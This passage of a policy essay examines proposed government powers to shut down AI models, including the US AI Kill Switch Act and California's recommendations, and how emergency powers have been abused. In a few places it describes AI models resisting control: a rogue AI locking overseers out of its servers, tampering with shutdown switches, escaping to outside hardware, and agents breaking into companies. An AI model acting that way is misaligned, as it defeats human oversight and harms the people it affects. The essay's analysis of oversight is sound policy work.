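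Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by requiring companies to prepare their own controls, but it does not cover a model that has moved to hardware its developer doesn't own.

A week after the bill appeared, the lawyers Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen attacked the whole idea in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). Their essay opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. They call this good science fiction but a bad basis for policy. The scenario does show a practical problem, since a switch is useless against a model that can tamper with it. The bill requires a company to have a switch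 but does not require the switch to work independently of the AI system.

Supporters think the duty would help the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compared the controls to car brakes and predicted that developers who can stop their agents will release products faster and win more customers. The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported guaranteed shutdown capability. Both points are stronger evidence for requiring companies to build shutdown controls than for letting a Secretary trigger a shutdown, which is the more contentious half of the bill.

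### The bill's chances, and other proposals in Congress

The bill, H.R. 9917, was in committee in August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. That month Lieu said Congress had to pass it this year because advanced models were already breaking into other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that he wanted the shutdown powers passed in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress. If both chambers have not passed the bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

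Other AI bills before Congress include S. 5417 in the Senate and one from Representative Kean in the House. On 19 November, House members Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. The act would give the government targeted emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

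A danger can exist before any harm does, so this trigger would allow earlier action than the Kill Switch Act's. The official with the one-in-twelve alarm could reasonably call it a serious danger if the possible harm were large enough, but would also have to show that the danger was immediate. The trigger is vague, however, and Bureau of AI objects that its wording calls for judgement without specifying what evidence would be enough. The better design would probably combine the two triggers, with a danger test for a short pause and a list of incidents for anything longer.

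An updated version of the proposed FRONTIER Act would create an Office of AI Security, broaden incident reporting to include deception by models, and add civil penalties for near misses. If the penalties apply to near misses themselves rather than to hiding them, companies would have a reason to stop looking for near misses.

### California's order and recommendations

Governor Gavin Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It imposed nothing on AI companies. It gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on whether four changes to state law were feasible and likely to work:

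- placing independent inspectors inside the largest developers' laboratories
- having independent organisations verify the safety documents that developers file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing independent checks that it works
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include more kinds of loss of control

The third item reversed Newsom's earlier position. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that he vetoed a bill with a kill switch in 2024. The continuing checks would go further than the federal bill, which requires the government to verify only that a company has obeyed an order. If nobody tests a switch before the order arrives, it may have an undetected software fault.

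The agency consulted four outside experts and the state's emergency services office. On 18 November Newsom published the resulting recommendations, which Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises. They include authority for the state to order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency". An immediate order would take effect before a court could review it, so companies' protection would depend on how soon a judge had to hear the case afterwards.

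The trigger is narrower than the word "emergency" suggests. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that state officials could use the power when companies refuse to contain systems that go awry. The Australian rule is similar but broader, since it applies when a company is "unwilling or unable" to act. In July, OpenAI tried to shut down its research model and took ten days to do it. A bill that required a refusal would give officials no power over a company that was cooperating but failing.

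In other respects, the recommendations would go further than the Kill Switch Act. They call for independent testing during training and development as well as after release, so even a model that a company never sold could be inspected. They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would mostly affect models inside the laboratory.

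The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. With the shorter deadline, the state would have received a warning before the July break-in only if the wider definition had also been in force and OpenAI's staff had understood what the 27 June alert meant.

Inspectors would also have to check the shutdown switches, and the recommendations are meant to make them more independent. The state would license inspectors, could revoke their licences and might assign them to companies instead of letting developers choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. METR had some experience of this pressure because OpenAI had chosen which seven days of the July incident METR would examine.

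California is well placed to enforce such a law. According to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco. State officials could direct the companies even if their models ran on machines elsewhere. But a company might argue that one state cannot shut down a service used across the country, and Congress could override the state's law. Jacobs has described the SAFE AI Act as a floor that would leave states free to go further.

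For now, California has to rely on ordinary law. In the week of the recommendations, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over attacks by its agents, four months after the Hugging Face break-in. The shutdown power still needs a bill, which legislators can introduce when they return on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor in January, has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to treat it as urgent.

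## Preventing misuse of emergency powers

A government with the power to shut down dangerous AI models could also use that power against a developer it dislikes. The usual argument for accepting this risk is that only ministers and their officials can act quickly enough in a crisis. But they also decide whether there is a crisis, and they may benefit if it continues. Lawyers and economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in connection with terrorism, epidemics and natural disasters.

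### A larger majority for each renewal

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman expected a cycle in which each terrorist attack produced repressive laws that outlasted it. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) proposed giving governments emergency powers that would become steadily harder to keep. The last column of this table shows how many opponents could end the emergency in a 100-member chamber if every member voted.

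| Period | Approval needed | Opponents needed to end it |
|---|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not sitting | None | None can |
| Next two to three months | Simple majority | 50 |
| Next two months | 60% | 41 |
| Next two months | 70% | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 21 |

After six or seven months, a government would therefore need the support of nearly everybody. Ackerman thought this would also restrain it earlier, because ministers would have a reason to behave well if they were going to need the opposition's votes later. Legislators could vote for the emergency while the public was frightened and against it later without looking weak. Since ministers would also have more reason to hide their mistakes, Ackerman wanted opposition parties to hold most of the seats on the oversight committees and to see every document.

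South Africa has a simpler version. A simple majority can approve an emergency for up to 21 days and then extend it by up to three months, but each later extension needs a 60% majority. When Ackerman wrote, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats (66.5%), so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without any other party's votes.

Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, objected to any talk of setting aside the ordinary constitution in an emergency. Vermeule (2011), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, thought Ackerman's plan would defeat itself. The plan is vulnerable if a legislature adopts it as an ordinary statute, as Ackerman suggested for the United States, because a frightened majority could repeal it.

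The plan also assumes that the danger fades. Criminals who have stolen a model's weights can still use them a year later, when 21 legislators out of 100 could end an order that the other 79 thought necessary. Regular votes on one company's product would attract intense lobbying. For a direction to a single AI company, requiring stronger evidence at each renewal would probably work better than requiring a larger majority.

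### Can anyone else stop a government in a crisis?

In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that legislatures and courts "come too late" to crises. They compared the US responses to the 2001 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. In both cases the threat was complicated, experts disagreed about it, and the public wanted action. Legislators knew how little they understood, so they gave the executive branch most of what it asked for.

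Congress authorised military force a week after the 2001 attacks. In 2008 the House of Representatives first rejected the Treasury's request for $700 billion to buy troubled assets. Share prices fell sharply, and within two weeks of the request Congress had given the Treasury more power than it had asked for, but also more oversight. The Supreme Court did not rule on the president's counterterrorism powers until 2004. It decided against the government in 2006 and 2008, but did not order anyone's release in either case.

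In *Law Matters, Even to the Executive*, Mortenson (2014) reviewed a later book by the same two authors and rejected their view that only politics restrains a president. He relied on case studies by Jack Goldsmith in which legal rules led officials to abandon security policies that the president and his supporters wanted. Mortenson argued that the rules had this effect because Americans, including officials, care about obeying the law. He warned that this restraint could weaken if enough influential people insisted that it didn't exist.

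In *The Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) surveyed more than 100 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had played important roles in limiting what national governments did.

Posner and Vermeule's argument for deferring to the executive is mostly right for the first few days of an emergency. No judge could assess an escaped model on the same afternoon that a minister heard about it. The argument is much weaker for the following weeks. In March 2026 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic within weeks, although the government had cited national security. A legislature that expects to be frightened and badly informed in an emergency can also set limits in advance that apply unless it votes to remove them.

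### Emergency powers and deaths in natural disasters

About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) tested whether stronger provisions save lives in natural disasters. They used data from 1990 to 2011 on up to 122 countries, counting only years in which a disaster affected at least one in a thousand citizens. This gave them up to 1,511 observations, each covering one country in one year.

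They scored each constitution on how easily a government could declare an emergency and on the powers it gained by doing so, such as dissolving parliament, suspending basic rights, seizing property or censoring the press. They then compared the number of people killed, controlling for factors including the number affected, national income, population, region and type of government.

Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in disasters in countries whose constitutions gave the government more emergency powers. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of this correlation. In larger disasters, governments with more emergency powers also committed more abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. Bjørnskov and Voigt thought the most plausible explanation was that governments were using disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

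A weakness of that explanation is that the link was about the same whether or not a government declared an emergency, which is odd if using the powers caused the deaths. Generous emergency powers may instead be more common in countries that prepare badly for floods and earthquakes, in ways the controls didn't capture. The scores also left out powers in ordinary statutes, such as Britain's Civil Contingencies Act. The study is weak evidence against a narrow power to pause an AI model, but it is a fair reason not to add powers over speech or protest to the same law.

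*Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, examined 853 emergency declarations and classified 115 of them, about one in seven, as unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more common under autocratic governments and after political unrest. Among 97 emergencies that followed domestic events, they were also more common where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency. A long list of triggers, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, may therefore do little to prevent misuse.

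### How American emergencies became permanent

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 was meant to stop emergencies from continuing indefinitely. Congress ended the existing ones and gave itself the power to end any new one by a simple majority in each house, without the president's signature. Each new emergency would also lapse after a year unless the president renewed it.

In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overrule the executive in this way without giving the president a chance to veto the decision. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and they could not override the veto. Under the Act, each house "shall meet" every six months to consider ending an emergency, but Ackerman noted that neither had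 done so by 2004.

The annual expiry date has been no more effective, because the president can renew an emergency by publishing a short notice. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counted 48 active national emergencies by March 2026, up from around 40 in January 2025 (Little, 2025). President Carter declared the oldest on 14 November 1979, when he froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists a renewal on 5 November 2025. A separate Iranian emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late.

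The total number of declared emergencies overstates how much emergency rule Americans live under. Of the first 33 declarations on the Brennan Center's list, 31 involved the law that presidents use for economic sanctions. But according to *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026), a declaration can also unlock nearly 100 other legal provisions that require no further justification. On the first day of his second term, President Trump declared an energy emergency because the country supposedly produced too little energy. Federal agencies used it to keep coal plants open and scale back environmental reviews, while the administration obstructed new wind farms. In January 2026, Trump renewed the emergency for another year without further explanation.

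Legislatures can also overreact to misuse. All fifty US governors used sweeping emergency powers during the pandemic, and many state legislatures later took some of those powers away. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, calls this a shortsighted overcorrection. If a minister misused a power over AI in its first year, parliament might repeal it before a real emergency arrived.

### What each safeguard prevents

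An expiry date, or sunset, stops an emergency order from staying in force merely because nobody wants to be blamed for lifting it. The American experience shows that an expiry date fails if the official who made the order can also renew it. An absolute limit, such as the 90 days and single 60-day extension in Poland's constitution, can end emergency powers while the danger continues, which Ackerman thought would tempt officials to break the law. An emergency order on AI should therefore expire within days unless someone other than the minister renews it on new evidence.

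Publishing the reasons for using emergency powers prevents a government from changing its justification later, as the British Treasury did over Bank Mellat. It also lets anyone spot a pretext by comparing the stated reason with what the government does. The contradiction over wind farms was obvious because Trump had stated his reason for declaring the energy emergency.

Requiring a second decision-maker guards against one official's mistake or grudge. In the Roman Republic, the consul who appointed an emergency dictator could not choose himself, so consuls had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. But a second person can also block a good order. Suppose two officials each wrongly approve 10% of bad orders and wrongly reject 10% of good ones. If they judge independently and both must agree, only 1% of bad orders get through, but 19% of good ones fail. That is probably too many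 for a one-day pause, but it is acceptable for an order lasting weeks, because officials can gather more evidence and apply again.

With rapid court review, a company does not have to wait until the damage is done to win its case, as Bank Mellat had to. Ackerman doubted that judges should review a declaration of emergency immediately after an attack. He was more interested in a French rule under which the president must consult the constitutional court and publish its opinion, but may ignore it. But an AI order affects one company and raises narrower questions, so a judge could decide within a few days whether it should continue. If the judge has not ruled by then, the order should lapse, though the judge should be able to take a short extension. Under American bank resolution law, the government would instead win by default.

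Compensation discourages officials from acting carelessly when somebody else would bear the cost. Ackerman wanted the security services to pay innocent detainees from their own budgets, so that releasing people quickly would be cheaper than continuing to arrest more. With AI, the same rule could deter a small regulator from ordering justified pauses. In the earlier example, a one-day pause cost £20 million and about eleven in twelve alarms were false, so twelve justified pauses would lead to claims of about £220 million. It would be better for the government to compensate companies from central funds, with the regulator paying a small share. A company whose own carelessness caused the alarm should receive less.

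Finally, a duty to restore service prevents an order from doing harm after the danger has passed. The order should specify what evidence would end it and who must check it. Once the company meets those conditions, the minister should have to lift the order, and the company should have to restore service, starting with hospitals and other essential users. Officials can keep adding demands if the conditions aren't published, and a company that has already lost money may be slow to reconnect its least profitable customers.

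### Secrecy and the right to answer

Several of these safeguards depend on information that a government may have good reason to hide, such as a way around a model's safeguards or the identity of a spy. But a company cannot contest evidence it hasn't seen, and the June letter to Anthropic contained no evidence.

British courts sometimes use a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret evidence and argues on behalf of the party barred from seeing it. The advocate generally cannot discuss that evidence with that party. This is a serious handicap in a dispute about AI, because the developer's engineers may be the only people who can explain why a suspicious log is harmless.

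The best compromise is to decide separately what the company, the court and the public may know. The company should nearly always receive the technical details at once. The judge should see everything, including how the government obtained the information. The public should at least learn that the order exists, unless a judge agrees that disclosing even that would be dangerous. If officials suspect someone at the company, they could brief a few named employees rather than all of its management.

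Secrecy should also expire. Ackerman points out that much operational information loses its value within about a week. The law could require a ministry to publish its reasons after 30 days, unless a judge allows it to withhold parts for longer. The opposition-led committees Ackerman proposes would add another check, because their members would have a political interest in exposing abuse but would not want voters to blame them for helping terrorists.

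### Drafting the powers before a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, argues that governments may agree on strong international rules for AI only after a disaster. The United States and China currently see more advantage in competing than in cooperating. Governments in a crisis tend to use whatever mechanisms already exist, so the paper recommends that countries draft agreements now so that they can adopt them quickly later.

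The Kigali Amendment of 2016, an international agreement to phase down a group of refrigerant gases, is an example of drafting an agreement early. A complete American-led draft existed for years before enough countries were willing to accept it. Chatham House suggests fixing the main obligations of an AI agreement in advance and writing the other parts as modules that governments can choose from to suit the crisis. Existing bodies should enforce the agreement where possible.

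Safeguards in national law are also best negotiated before a crisis, if Posner and Vermeule are right that frightened legislators give the government most of what it wants. Officials can draft emergency orders in advance too. A template order to pause an AI system could contain the expiry date, the court's deadline and the conditions for switching the system back on, with blanks for the company's name and the evidence. Lawyers could test it in an exercise with a developer and discover, for example, that the company cannot separate foreign users from domestic ones.

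The main objection to creating emergency powers in advance is that governments will be more likely to use them. In 1952, when the US Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson warned that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". There is some evidence for this. In other research, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments declare more emergencies after natural disasters when declaring one is easy, but found no such effect after political unrest.

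A government without a suitable power may misuse an unsuitable one, as the US government did when it applied export law to Anthropic's models. A broad power can stay unused, as Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act apparently has since 2004. An order prepared in detail beforehand need not be easy to issue. The draft can require a second signature and a court hearing, safeguards that ministers writing a new law during a crisis would be tempted to leave out.

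Chatham House proposes that national contingency powers activate automatically under pre-defined conditions, which is the riskiest part of its plan. Automatic activation would prevent ministers from hesitating, and Chatham House wants courts and public scrutiny to limit the powers. But if most alarms are false, most activations will be mistakes. An alarm could safely trigger a demand for information or an order to preserve logs, but a person should still have to decide whether to shut down a model and sign the order to do so.
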